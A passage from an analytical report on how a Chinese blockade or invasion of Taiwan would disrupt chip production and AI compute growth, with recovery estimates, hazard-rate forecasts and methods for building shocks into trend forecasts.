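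The games ran for 20 simulated weeks, and their results varied widely. In one, the United States and Taiwan escorted convoys while China attacked ships offshore. Power fell to 35% and then recovered completely, but more than a hundred merchant ships were lost. In another, China also bombed the power grid, and supply met only 24% of demand.

TSMC uses about 8% of Taiwan's electricity. With power at 35% of normal, running its factories at full rate would take almost a quarter of what was left, and a government desperate for American help might accept that. But the factories also need imported gases, chemicals and spare parts, and ASML keeps teams of engineers next to TSMC's plants to maintain the machines it supplies, according to ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*. A blockade that stopped flights would also reduce sales sooner than a factory fire would, because even finished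 chips could not leave.

The factories would still be standing afterwards. Samsung's plant in Texas needed about six weeks to return to normal after the 2021 winter storm cut its power. A leading-edge plant left without power for months would probably take longer to recover, but far less time than a new one would take to build.

Taiwan could make itself less vulnerable. CSIS recommended extending the life of Taiwan's last nuclear plant, which closed in May 2025. A preliminary count showed that voters passed a referendum on 28 November 2026 to end the policy of going without nuclear power, but Vigil Consilium found that no regulatory step on any reactor had followed.

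### Invasion

An invasion would probably end production even if no bomb hit a factory. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that even without a war between China and the United States, the Taiwanese government, TSMC's employees or other loyalists might sabotage the factories, China might destroy them if it were about to lose them, or suppliers might switch off software the machines need. ASML can reportedly disable its EUV machines remotely, and the Dutch government has tested the idea in invasion simulations, according to Kumar. American officials have considered evacuating TSMC's engineers or sending troops to guard the factories, and a US Army journal has advocated bombing them.

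Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that Taiwan would demolish its own chip factories. They argue that the threat would hardly deter China, whose claim to the island predates the chip industry, and that carrying it out would wreck Taiwan's economy and give allies one less reason to help. They find quiet sabotage more credible, such as damaging the photomasks that carry the circuit patterns. They consider an evacuation of key staff unlikely, because it would work only if the organizers correctly identified the irreplaceable staff and those people were willing to return when needed.

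To run captured factories, China would need TSMC's and ASML's engineers to cooperate and foreign suppliers to keep delivering. Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association told ChinaTalk that Taiwan's value lies in its workforce and that retraining one would take a generation. He did not think ASML would keep sending engineers after an invasion. An invasion would therefore most likely cut everyone off from Taiwan's chip output, including China. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security, warns only that the West would lose access to new AI chips.

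### A settlement that redirects chips

China might get chips without landing any troops. Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which Beijing disrupts traffic around Taiwan until TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion, then offers to buy 51% of the company and guarantee safe passage. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, suggests that the United States might loosen export controls or let China have TSMC's or ASML's technology as part of a peace deal, particularly if American leaders did not yet see AI as decisive.

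World chip output would barely change in this case, but its distribution could. Suppose Chinese firms now get about an eighth of new AI chips, in line with ChinaTalk's estimate of their share of existing compute. If a settlement gave them another fifth of all new chips, they would receive 2.6 times as many as before, and everyone else would receive 23% fewer, a loss equal to about three and a half months of growth. Such a settlement could change the balance between the United States and China more than four years of export controls have.

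### From 20 months to 15 years

Published estimates of the time needed to replace Taiwan's production differ by a factor of nine. The short one is 20 months for other firms to catch up with TSMC, from a report quoted in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. The post does not give that report's assumptions. Twenty months is about as long as it takes to build a factory in Taiwan. TrendForce's *Building a Fab in the U.S. Reportedly Costs Double* (2025) cites an executive at Exyte, which engineers such plants, who said a recent large one took 19 months. He also said that building in the United States takes twice as long and costs twice as much, which would be about 38 months. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, puts construction time at two to three years. So 20 months is plausible only for factories that are already partly built, and only if machines, staff and chip designs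 are ready when the building is.

Getting new machines could easily be the slowest part of rebuilding TSMC's capacity. Yadav and Reason write that TSMC owns half of all ASML's machines. ASML has sold more than 300 EUV machines and sells about 50 a year, so replacing TSMC's share would take about three years of ASML's entire output.

Chip designs can't quickly move to other factories either. Stratechery says it takes years to get a chip working on a new manufacturing process, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say the other factories would have no free capacity. Moving designs to TSMC's Arizona plants would be easier, since they run the same processes as its plants in Taiwan.

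ChinaTalk wrote in 2022 that if war or an embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry, world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The estimate assumes that the engineers' knowledge is lost along with the buildings, and that replacing everything costs trillions of dollars. In the accompanying interview, Breckenfeld guessed that building factories elsewhere would take a few years, which he called optimistic, and that losing access to Taiwan's engineers would set technology back at least a decade.

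The 15-year figure is probably too pessimistic about quantity. Taiwan accounts for about a fifth of all semiconductor production, according to Vision of Humanity, and losing that share would not by itself return output to early-2000s levels. Output would fall that far only if plants in other countries stalled too, which is possible because Taiwanese firms dominate some specialised materials. The estimate also predates TSMC's production in Arizona.

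Taken together, the estimates suggest roughly the following.

| What is lost | Time to regain pre-war output |
|---|---|
| Power and shipping only | Weeks to months after they return |
| The factories, while most engineers escape | Three to five years |
| The factories and most of the engineers | Ten years or more |

The second row is a judgement based on construction times, machine supply and the time needed to get a new plant working well. All three rows give the time for output to return to its pre-war level, which by then would be far below the pre-war trend.

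### How far would sales fall?

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post with a small simulation, assumes that an invasion would cut the supply of new chips to 10% or less of its previous level. The 10% figure is close to the share of leading-edge capacity outside Taiwan.

But AI firms could get more than their usual share of the surviving output by outbidding phone and computer makers. In 2025 the four big American chip designers used about 12% of the world's leading-edge processor output. If 9% of that output survived and they bought all of it, they would have three-quarters as many processors as they used that year. Their share has probably risen since. If it were now 18%, the surviving factories could meet half their needs.

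This is an upper limit, because it requires chip designs that suit the surviving factories, enough packaging capacity outside Taiwan, and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC* cites an analyst who expects that a wider conflict could knock out South Korean chipmakers too. A fall to about half is therefore a fairly good outcome after an invasion, and a fall to a tenth is a bad one.

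### The flow-and-stock calculation

Before a war, quarterly sales of AI compute double every nine months, or grow about 26% a quarter. If no chips retire, the stock grows at the same rate, and all of that growth comes from new sales. Each quarter's sales therefore make up 0.26/1.26, or about 21%, of the stock at the end of the quarter.

Set the stock at the start of the conflict to 1. On trend, it would multiply by 2^(24/9), or 6.35, in two years. If quarterly sales instead drop to a fraction f of their last pre-war level and stay there for eight quarters, the stock reaches

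1 + 8 × 0.206 × f

The lag, in months, is 9 × log₂(6.35 ÷ stock).

| Quarterly sales for two years | Stock after two years | Share of trend | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | 6.35 | 100% | None |
| Flat at the pre-war level | 2.65 | 42% | 11 months |
| Flat at half the pre-war level | 1.83 | 29% | 16 months |
| Flat at 10% of the pre-war level | 1.17 | 18% | 22 months |
| None | 1.00 | 16% | 24 months |

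If sales stayed flat for two years, AI compute would fall 11 months behind its trend, because it normally grows so fast. Cutting sales to a tenth over the same period would add only another 11 months. With no sales at all, the lag grows by one month for every month the conflict lasts, so a 20-week blockade that stopped all sales would leave the world four to five months behind.

What happens next depends on where sales restart. The following cases all begin after two years at 10%, with the stock 22 months behind.

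| Sales after the conflict | Lag two years later | Lag in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Jump straight back to the old trend line | 2 months | None |
| Restart from the pre-war level and grow 2.5-fold a year | 24 months | 24 months |
| Restart from 10% of that level and grow 2.5-fold a year | 41 months | 54 months |

Returning to the old growth rate is not enough to close the gap. In the second case, the industry follows the same path it would have taken, two years late. In the third, the stock of AI compute falls further behind after the war, because chips sold before the war make up much of the stock at first and weak new sales take time to affect the total.

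The first case would need quarterly sales to rise more than sixtyfold at once, which no industry could manage. More plausibly, sales would grow faster than before for several years. If they restarted from the pre-war level and grew fivefold a year, they would return to the pre-war trend after about 2.7 years. Sales would then have to rise above that trend to replace the chips that weren't made during the war, although those chips would matter less each year as the total stock grew.

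These figures assume that the stock of AI compute would otherwise have kept growing 2.5-fold a year. If growth had slowed to 1.5-fold a year anyway, a two-year halt would still put the stock 24 months behind, but at 44% of its trend level instead of 16%. Industry could close that gap much more easily.

### Who would have more compute afterwards?

The United States would enter a conflict with far more compute than China. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese firms will have 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, or about 1.3 million B300-equivalents. It also expects American companies to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026. At the trend growth rate, a year's sales are about 60% of the stock, so the world would have roughly 11.5 million B300-equivalents, with about 10.2 million belonging to firms outside China. Those firms, most of them American, would have nearly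 eight times as much compute as Chinese firms.

Suppose an invasion cuts American output to a tenth for two years, while Huawei makes 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, the top of the institute's range, and doubles its output every year. Firms outside China would add about 1.4 million chips and Huawei almost 1 million. The ratio would fall from about eight to about five.

| Years after the invasion | Outside China (millions of B300-equivalents) | Chinese firms |
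|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 13.0 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 14.3 | 21.5 |

China would take the lead in the sixth year if American output never recovered. Who comes out ahead therefore depends on whether recovery takes closer to 20 months or 15 years. Doubling every year would also be hard for Huawei because it is short of memory, and the table assumes that Chinese firms keep the compute they rent abroad.

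Several other arguments favour the United States. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute, and that in a war the United States would almost certainly stop chip sales to China and crack down on smuggling. Wu Cheng-wen, the head of Taiwan's National Science Council, says China's chip industry is more than ten years behind Taiwan's (Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC*), though he has an interest in saying so. Vision of Humanity expects the countries already paying for new factories, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, to recover best.

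China might fare better than the West in a war over Taiwan because its chip factories are at home. Its chip industry would lose some foreign suppliers, but an enemy could hardly stop production without bombing the mainland. China also seems to be preparing to do without Taiwan. Its regulators are considering a ban on Chinese firms using foreign chipmakers such as TSMC for advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes strategy games in which China's capture of TSMC's factories set Western AI firms back significantly, and China sometimes gained if it could restart them. These results reflect what informed players expect, and the players could ignore the difficulty of finding engineers willing to run the factories.

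The simulation in *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* is more favourable to China than the table above. After an invasion in November 2026, the leading Chinese company has done as much computing as its American rival by late 2028, even though Washington has pooled other American firms' chips to help the rival. But the simulation has the Chinese company's compute growing fivefold every year. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese firms' compute to grow only 1.9-fold in 2027, even without a war and with rented chips still available. At anything like that rate, the Chinese company would not catch up by late 2028.

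### Losses in the wider economy

The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates that a full-scale war over Taiwan would cost the world economy $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of its annual output, and that a blockade would cost $2.7 trillion. In the first year of a blockade, world output would fall by 2.8%, China's by about 7% and Taiwan's by almost 40%. An older White House estimate, quoted by The Wire China, is nearly $500 billion, but it counts only the revenue that electronic device makers would lose if Taiwan's processor factories stopped.

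ChinaTalk compares a conflict over Taiwan with the pandemic. Goldman Sachs estimated that a 20% shortage of chips would take 0.5 to 1 percentage point off economic growth. ChinaTalk warns that the damage from a larger shortage could be more than proportional, because whole industries shut down once they run out of chips.

A deep recession would reduce what companies can spend on AI, but this would matter little in the first years of a war, because chip supply would limit growth more than budgets would. The recession would do more harm later, when chipmakers needed customers willing to pay for replacement factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that even without a war, the risk of one could make investors hesitate to build in Taiwan, which would slow the growth of supply.

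### What would soften the blow

Chips already in data centres would keep running. In the worst case above, the stock of chips stops growing but does not shrink much, so AI companies could go on training and serving models at about the pre-war scale. If Washington gave one company its rivals' chips, that company's compute would rise about 2.5 times, according to the simulation in *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*. This would be a one-time gain equal to about a year of normal growth. Attacks on data centres would reduce the compute that companies already have, and *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* expects such attacks if leaders on either side come to see AI as central to the war.

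War could also raise spending on AI. But chip factories could not raise output by adding shifts, as American war plants did in the 1940s, so money spent on AI chips after the loss of Taiwan would at first mostly raise prices. Later, the spending could speed up recovery by paying for engineers who had left Taiwan and for factories in the United States that would otherwise be too expensive. According to the analyst cited by Tom's Hardware, Intel and other companies with their own factories would gain customers, while firms such as Nvidia that only design chips would suffer heavy losses.

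Forecasters on a small play-money market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, put the chance that a war would bring forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, at 18%. So few people traded on it that the number reflects little more than a handful of opinions. Still, a low probability makes sense, because extra military research spending would have to more than offset a one-to-two-year lag in compute from the loss of chips.

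## How likely are these shocks?

A forecast of AI compute should weigh a Taiwan war by both its probability and the years of growth that could be lost. Published probabilities are hard to compare because they have different deadlines and count different events. For example, a 40% chance by 2030 and a 70% chance by 2035 can imply almost the same annual risk.

### Hazard rates

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. If the rate h stays constant, the chance of getting through n years without the event is (1 − h)^n, so the chance that it happens at some point in those years is

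P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

Turned round, the formula gives the yearly rate behind a dated probability:

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

Even if each shock is rare, the chance of at least one can be high. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year, or about once a century, has an 18% chance of happening within 20 years. Five such events, if independent, give 100 chances of 1% over the same period, so the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

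### Forecasts of an attack on Taiwan

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes two prices from Manifold, a market that uses play money: 22% for an invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 and 37% for one before 2030. The post gives Xi Jinping's age as 72 and alludes to his September 2025 remarks about living to 150, so it dates from between then and June 2026. If we count from the start of 2026, both prices imply an 11% to 12% chance of an invasion each year if none has happened yet.

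A July 2025 copy of Manifold's *Will China attempt to invade Taiwan by the end of 2027?*, apparently the same market, shows 20%. If the risk per month had stayed constant, the price should have fallen to about 16% by January 2026 because less time was left. It rose instead, so traders had come to see the danger as greater. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* was at 35% in April 2026. One of its traders cites a March 2025 estimate of 43% from Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes. The forecasters' individual answers ranged from 20% to 70%.

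The 2030 market pays out according to casens (2022), *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, a question on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions. To count as an invasion, China must send at least 1,000 military personnel to Taiwan to bring the main island under its rule. A blockade or the seizure of a small outlying island does not count. Metaculus covers blockades in a separate question, *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023).

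| Event | Source and date | Probability | Implied hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion by end of 2027 | Manifold, July 2025 | 20% | 9% |
| Invasion by end of 2027 | Manifold, about January 2026 | 22% | 12% |
| Invasion before 2028 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 10% | 5% |
| Invasion before 2030 | Sentinel, March 2025 | 43% | 11% |
| Invasion before 2030 | Manifold, April 2026 | 35% | 11% |
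| Blockade before 2030 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 40% | 12% |
| Blockade before 2035 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 70% | 12% |

Metaculus forecasters therefore put the yearly chance of an invasion at less than half of the Manifold traders' estimate. They also gave China a 13% chance of controlling at least half of Taiwan before 2030. Earlier in 2025 they had put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%, so they seem to expect about half of attempts to succeed.

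### Surveys and intelligence assessments

Surveys usually report the share of experts who expect an event, which is not the same as the event's probability. In late 2025, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries for *Welcome to 2036* (2026), and 70% agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. If those 70% each thought the chance was 55% and the rest thought it was 5%, the average estimate would be only 40%.

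The share has also varied, from 70% in the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2033* to 50% a year later, then 65% in its *Welcome to 2035*. China's intentions may have changed that much, but a different mix of respondents could also explain the swings.

China specialists give much lower answers to narrower questions. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviews forecasts published from 2013 to 2023. In a CSIS survey of 64 China experts in 2022, only 8% considered an invasion within ten years likely or very likely, while 52% said the same of force short of invasion. In 2023, another survey asked 354 international relations scholars how likely China was to use force against Taiwan in the next year, including in clashes short of an invasion. The median answer was 10% to 19%.

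The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed experts about a broader event, a severe crisis across the Taiwan Strait that involves the United States. They gave it at least an even chance of happening in 2026, according to *Five Takeaways From CFR’s 2026 Conflict Risk Assessment*. But they gave at least an even chance to 28 of the survey's 30 scenarios. One of those, renewed fighting between Iran and Israel, broke out within months.

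The council's experts have rated a Taiwan crisis "moderate", which now means an even chance, every year since 2021, according to Taipei Times (2021) and ThePrint's *China-Taiwan conflict major concern for US* (2025). The closest event to such a crisis from 2021 to 2025 came in August 2022, when China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi's visit. If the true chance had been 50% a year, there would have been about a 19% chance of at most one crisis in those five years. The experts have probably been somewhat too pessimistic, but five years is too little data to be sure.

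American intelligence agencies give no percentage for the likelihood of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Their annual report of 18 March 2026 concluded that China's leadership has no current plan to invade in 2027 (Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026)). It also found that China has no fixed timeline for unification and that Chinese officials think a landing would carry a high risk of failure (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026)). A few months earlier, the Pentagon had reported that China wanted its forces to be able to win a war over the island by 2027. This is compatible with the agencies' assessment, since China can build that ability without planning to invade that year.

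Critics quoted by The Washington Times (2026) think the agencies play down the danger. Jim Fanell, a retired navy intelligence chief, blames analysts who have built their careers on engagement with China. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, put the Taiwan Strait first in its survey of China's security risks for 2026.

### Pandemics, sea lanes and export controls

The other shocks have more historical cases to count. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in the journal *PNAS*, compiled a record of epidemics since 1600 and measured each by the share of the world's population it killed per year. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now occurs about once in 400 years, with a 95% interval from 332 to 489. Large epidemics are less rare than a bell curve would imply, because their frequency falls only slowly as the death rate rises. Marani and colleagues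 also warned that new diseases jumping from animals could triple the yearly chance of an extreme epidemic in the coming decades.

Milder pandemics are much more common. There have been five since 1900: influenza in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and COVID-19 in 2020. Only COVID-19 disrupted the chip industry, which hardly existed before the 1960s.

Ships have lost normal use of a major sea passage for months at least four times since 1956. The Suez Canal closed in 1956–57 and again from 1967 to 1975, most container lines began avoiding the Red Sea in late 2023, and the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026. Because two of the four disruptions began within roughly the past three years, the long-run average may underestimate how often they will happen in the near future.

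The US has tightened its export controls on AI chips or chipmaking tools in every calendar year since 2022. Laplace's rule, a simple way to turn a short record into a probability, adds one imaginary year with new tightening and one without it. Five years out of five then become six out of seven, or an 86% chance of further tightening next year.

| Event | Basis | Chance per year | Within five years |
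|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic as intense as 1918 | Marani and colleagues | 0.25% | 1% |
| The same, if the risk triples | Marani and colleagues | 0.75% | 4% |
| Any pandemic | Five since 1900 | 4% | 18% |
| Major sea passage closed for months | Four since 1956 | 6% | 25% |
| Tighter US chip controls | Five years out of five | 86% | Over 99% |

Forecasters should therefore expect some new chip controls in the normal course of events. The uncertainty is how strict they will be and whether Washington will later loosen them, as it did in 2025.

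### How good are the numbers?

Long-dated market prices can stay wrong for years because traders earn little by correcting them. Suppose a trader in April 2026 believed the chance of an invasion before 2030 was 20%, while the market price implied 35%. A bet against an invasion would cost 65 and pay 100 if none came. The expected gain is 23% over almost four years, or less than 6% a year. On Manifold, the gain is also in play money. Unclear rules make prices less reliable too. When a trader asked whether a successful blockade would count, the market's creator could only point to the Metaculus rules.

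Real money makes prediction market prices more responsive, but mostly when an event is close. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, found a spike in bets on the prediction market Polymarket an hour before American strikes began. Trading that late may reflect inside knowledge, and it does not help anyone planning years ahead.

The Metaculus crowd has only a short track record on Taiwan. The first part of the invasion question closed at the start of 2025 with no invasion, and Metaculus records a score of 90.6 for the crowd. On this scale, always saying 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. For a yes-or-no question the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened, so 90.6 corresponds to an average chance of invasion of about 6%. The crowd scored 92.9 on the blockade question, which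 corresponds to about 5%. Both scores are high, but a forecaster who had always said 1% would have scored 98.6.

A year without an invasion is only weak evidence about the annual risk of one. Such a year is 98% likely if the risk is 2% and 95% likely if it is 5%. It would take about 74 such years to make the 2% estimate ten times as credible, relative to the 5% estimate, as it was at the start.

Several confident predictions have already proved wrong. In 2021 Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, warned of an invasion within two years, and in 2023 he repeated the two-year warning. Mike Minihan, an American general, wrote in a leaked memo that he had a gut feeling the United States would be at war with China in 2025. Von Sydow, who lists these predictions, rates the reliability of individual forecasts as low and notes that no public study used a statistical model or even a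 base rate (how often such events have happened before).

China has not tried to land on Taiwan's main island since 1949. Applying Laplace's rule to those 77 years gives a crude base rate of 1.3% a year for an attempted landing. That is probably too low for today, because China's military lacked the ability to invade for most of that period.

Better data may not improve long-range forecasts much. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Predicting Taiwan's future seems closer to predicting border changes.

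The risk also changes over time. Hõbepappel (2026), in *Where There Is No Will*, considers an attack in 2027 or 2028 unlikely, partly because purges have reduced China's top military body to Xi and one other man. China's forces have also not yet adopted the joint training that a blockade or a landing would need. But Hõbepappel allows that the purges could instead point towards an early attack, if Xi removed his top general for opposing one.

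Metaculus forecasters seemed to expect the annual risk of invasion to fall. In 2025 they gave a 25% chance of invasion by 2030 and 35% by 2035, which implies an annual risk of about 6% at first and about 3% in the early 2030s. The estimated risk can fall this way even if no one thinks China will become more peaceful. If forecasters are unsure whether the annual risk is 1% or 15%, each year without an invasion makes 1% more plausible, and their average estimate falls.

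A 3% to 5% chance of an invasion each year seems reasonable, which falls between the base rate of 1.3% and Manifold's 11% or 12%. This range gives the most weight to Metaculus, whose forecasters have a scored record on this question, and is lowered somewhat to account for the purges and the intelligence assessment. The chance over five years is then 14% to 23%. A blockade is more likely, as nearly everyone von Sydow reviewed agreed, but Metaculus's estimate of 12% a year came from only 90 forecasters, compared with 886 for the invasion question.

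### One shock can bring another

The 63% chance of at least one shock in 20 years is based on the assumption that the five events are independent, but wars, embargoes and energy crises are not. A blockade of Taiwan would also close a major shipping route, cut the island's fuel supply and almost certainly bring new export controls.

If two independent events each have a 20% chance of happening in the next five years, there is a 36% chance that at least one happens and a 4% chance that both do. If the events are linked, so that the second has a 60% chance when the first happens but still 20% overall, the chance of both rises to 12% and the chance of at least one falls to 28%. A forecaster who treats linked risks like these as independent will therefore overstate how often something goes wrong and understate the chance of very bad outcomes.

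### Does AI make a war over Taiwan more or less likely?

AI could raise the risk of war if a government falling behind in a technology it considers decisive prefers to act before the gap widens. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China's leaders contemplate an invasion or blockade of Taiwan in response to America's lead in compute. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that very rapid AI progress would probably raise the risk of war, but that a war could easily start before then for older reasons, such as Xi's wish to settle Taiwan's status in his lifetime.

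There is little evidence that a government would start a war over AI. Export controls show only that Washington treats compute as a strategic asset, and Iran's threats against Stargate UAE show only that data centres can become targets once a war has begun.

The opposing argument, known as the "silicon shield", is that China and the United States both depend too heavily on Taiwan's chips to let the factories stop. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that the shield works instead because captured TSMC plants could not run without foreign suppliers. Plants that needed only Taiwanese inputs would be valuable to an invader.

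Pham and Scholten's study of trade and conflict found that trade still deters military clashes, but that what countries trade matters more than how much. The goods that deter are those that have no substitute and come from a single supplier. Russia's large energy trade did not stop it from going to war in 2022, and it then redirected its exports with manageable disruption. The finding draws on many kinds of disputes and goods, but it has never been tested on leading-edge chips. American intelligence agencies say they expect restraint because a landing would be difficult, which would be true even without a chip industry.

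Dependence on imports can also push a country towards war. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue, and that a country that depends heavily on imports it expects to lose has a reason to fight. Japan fits this pattern. It attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after the US cut off its oil, and then seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. If Copeland is right, export controls weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield", because a China already cut off from TSMC's best chips has less to lose by stopping their production. Chinese regulators' plans to keep domestic firms from using foreign chipmakers would have the same effect.

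Moving chip production from Taiwan to Arizona reduces the damage from an attack on Taiwan, but if the chips deter war, it also reduces America's reason to prevent one. If the new factories cut the damage by 30%, the expected loss still falls unless the probability of war rises by more than 43%. That is a large increase, so building abroad looks worthwhile for compute even if Taiwan's chips do deter war.

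Goldstein (2026), by contrast, worries in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that TSMC's American investment, about $250 billion for ten plants, will give Washington a stake in defending Taiwan and draw it into a war with a nuclear power. On this view, chips could make a Chinese attack less likely but increase the chance that an attack would lead to war between the United States and China. For AI compute, the second effect could outweigh the first, since a wider war could reach South Korea's memory plants and data centres on both sides.

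## How can a trend forecast include the chance of a shock?

A forecaster who accepts a 3% to 5% yearly chance of an invasion of Taiwan can account for it by widening the error bars, adding random jumps to the model, averaging several scenarios, or forecasting only the case without a shock and publishing the shock's probability beside it. These methods differ mainly in how much the forecaster needs to know about the shock.

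### Wider error bars

The simplest method leaves the central forecast alone and widens the band around it. Suppose a shock with a yearly chance h lowers the log of a series by B. It adds h(1 − h)B² to the variance of each year's change, so the yearly noise rises from K to

K′ = √(K² + h(1 − h)B²)

For the flow of AI compute, we use the K of 0.25 borrowed earlier from memory chips. A shock that removes two years of growth at 2.5-fold a year has a B of 1.83. With a hazard of 3%, K′ is 0.40, which makes the error bars 60% wider.

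The wider band represents the risk poorly because it extends as far above the trend as below it, and a war would not put AI compute two years ahead of its trend.

The extra term may also be unnecessary if K comes from hindcast errors, which already reflect some past shocks. Measuring those errors takes many test forecasts for similar technologies. Several studies cited by Farmer and Lafond found that error bands are too narrow when they are based instead on how closely a line fits its own data.

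### A random walk that sometimes jumps

Economists who study rare disasters treat them as a separate kind of surprise. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, asked why shares earn so much more than government bills, and argued that investors want compensation for events like world wars. His model of output is a random walk with drift plus one more term:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t) + v(t)

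In most years v(t) is zero. A disaster strikes with probability 1 − e^(−p), which is close to p when p is small, and v(t) then equals log(1 − b), where b is the share of output lost.

Barro estimated p and b from data on 35 countries over the twentieth century. He found 60 episodes in which output per person fell by at least 15%, an average of 1.7 per country. The average fall was 29%, and in ten cases it was 45% or more.

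Barro's disasters happen at once and do permanent damage. Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2010), in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, dropped both assumptions, using consumption data for 24 countries over more than a century. They split each loss into a permanent part and a temporary gap that closes over time. If the whole loss B arrives in one year and a share r of it is permanent, the loss remaining k years later is

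B × (r + (1 − r) × ρ^k)

Here ρ is the share of the temporary gap that remains from one year to the next. Nakamura and colleagues estimate it at about 0.5. In their data, consumption fell by 30% on average, about half of that drop was permanent, and a typical disaster lasted 6.5 years.

If r and ρ are both 0.5, a shock that puts the flow of AI compute 24 months behind its trend leaves it 15 months behind two years later. The lag never falls below 12 months.

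A forecaster can also use intervention analysis to estimate recovery from a particular past event. Box and Tiao set out the method in *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems* (1975), with examples from Los Angeles smog and consumer prices. The forecaster models the series as it would have run without the event, then adds an effect that starts on a known date and has a chosen shape.

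| Mark left by the shock | Effect k periods later |
|---|---|
| Dip | ω × δ^k |
| Level shift | ω |
| Slope change | ω × k |

The data determine ω, the size of the effect, and δ, the share of a dip that remains after each period. *Time Series Regression Models*, a textbook chapter, applies the method to American air travel after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Traffic was 31% below its expected level that month. Most of the loss then shrank by about a fifth each month, and traffic had recovered by late 2003.

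A computer turns these estimates into a forecast by simulating thousands of possible futures. In each simulated year, it adds the usual drift and noise and randomly determines whether a shock occurs. If one does, it draws the shock's size at random and lets part of the loss fade over time. Sorting the results gives the median and the 90th percentile.

The jump model needs more data than the other methods: the chance of a shock, the range of shock sizes, the share of the loss that is permanent and the speed of recovery. AI compute has not yet suffered a major shock, so all of these must come from other industries or from judgement. Even with 2,685 yearly observations, Nakamura and colleagues could only narrow the yearly chance of a disaster to between 0.4% and 2.3%. They also note that data tend to be missing for disaster years.

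### A weighted mixture of scenarios

A forecaster can instead write a complete forecast for each of a few scenarios, such as no shock, a blockade and an invasion, and weight each one by its probability. If F₁(t) is the chance of reaching a milestone by date t in scenario 1, and w₁ is the probability of that scenario, the combined forecast is

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …

The scenarios must not overlap, and the weights must add up to 1. The forecaster doesn't need a history of similar shocks but has to supply a date range for every scenario, including ones that have never happened.

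Suppose a trend puts a milestone five years away, with a standard deviation of two years. A hazard of 3% a year gives a 14% chance of a shock before the trend date. If a shock delays the milestone by D years, then

F(t) = 0.86 × Φ((t − 5)/2) + 0.14 × Φ((t − 5 − D)/2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The median is the date at which F(t) reaches 0.5. For a two-year delay that happens at 5.25 years, where the no-shock scenario contributes 0.86 × 0.55, or 0.473, and the shock scenario contributes 0.14 × 0.19, or 0.027.

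| | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 5 years | 7.6 years |
| 14% chance of a two-year delay | 3 months later | 5 months later |
| 14% chance of a five-year delay | 5 months later | 1.8 years later |

The median hardly moves because the undisturbed trend still has 86% of the probability. Even if the shock made the milestone impossible, the median would be only five months later. The forecast would have no 90th percentile, though, because the milestone would be reached in only 86% of futures. A forecaster can therefore almost ignore the shock when publishing a single date, but not when publishing a range.

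The result also depends on the annual chance of a shock. If that chance is 5%, the chance of a shock before the trend date is 23%, and a five-year delay makes the median date about nine months later and the 90th percentile 2.8 years later.

This calculation gives every future the same 14% risk, but the later a milestone would arrive, the more time there is for a war to come first. If the 3% hazard instead runs until the milestone would have arrived, a five-year delay pushes back the median by three and a half months and the 90th percentile by 2.3 years.

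### A conditional forecast with a probability beside it

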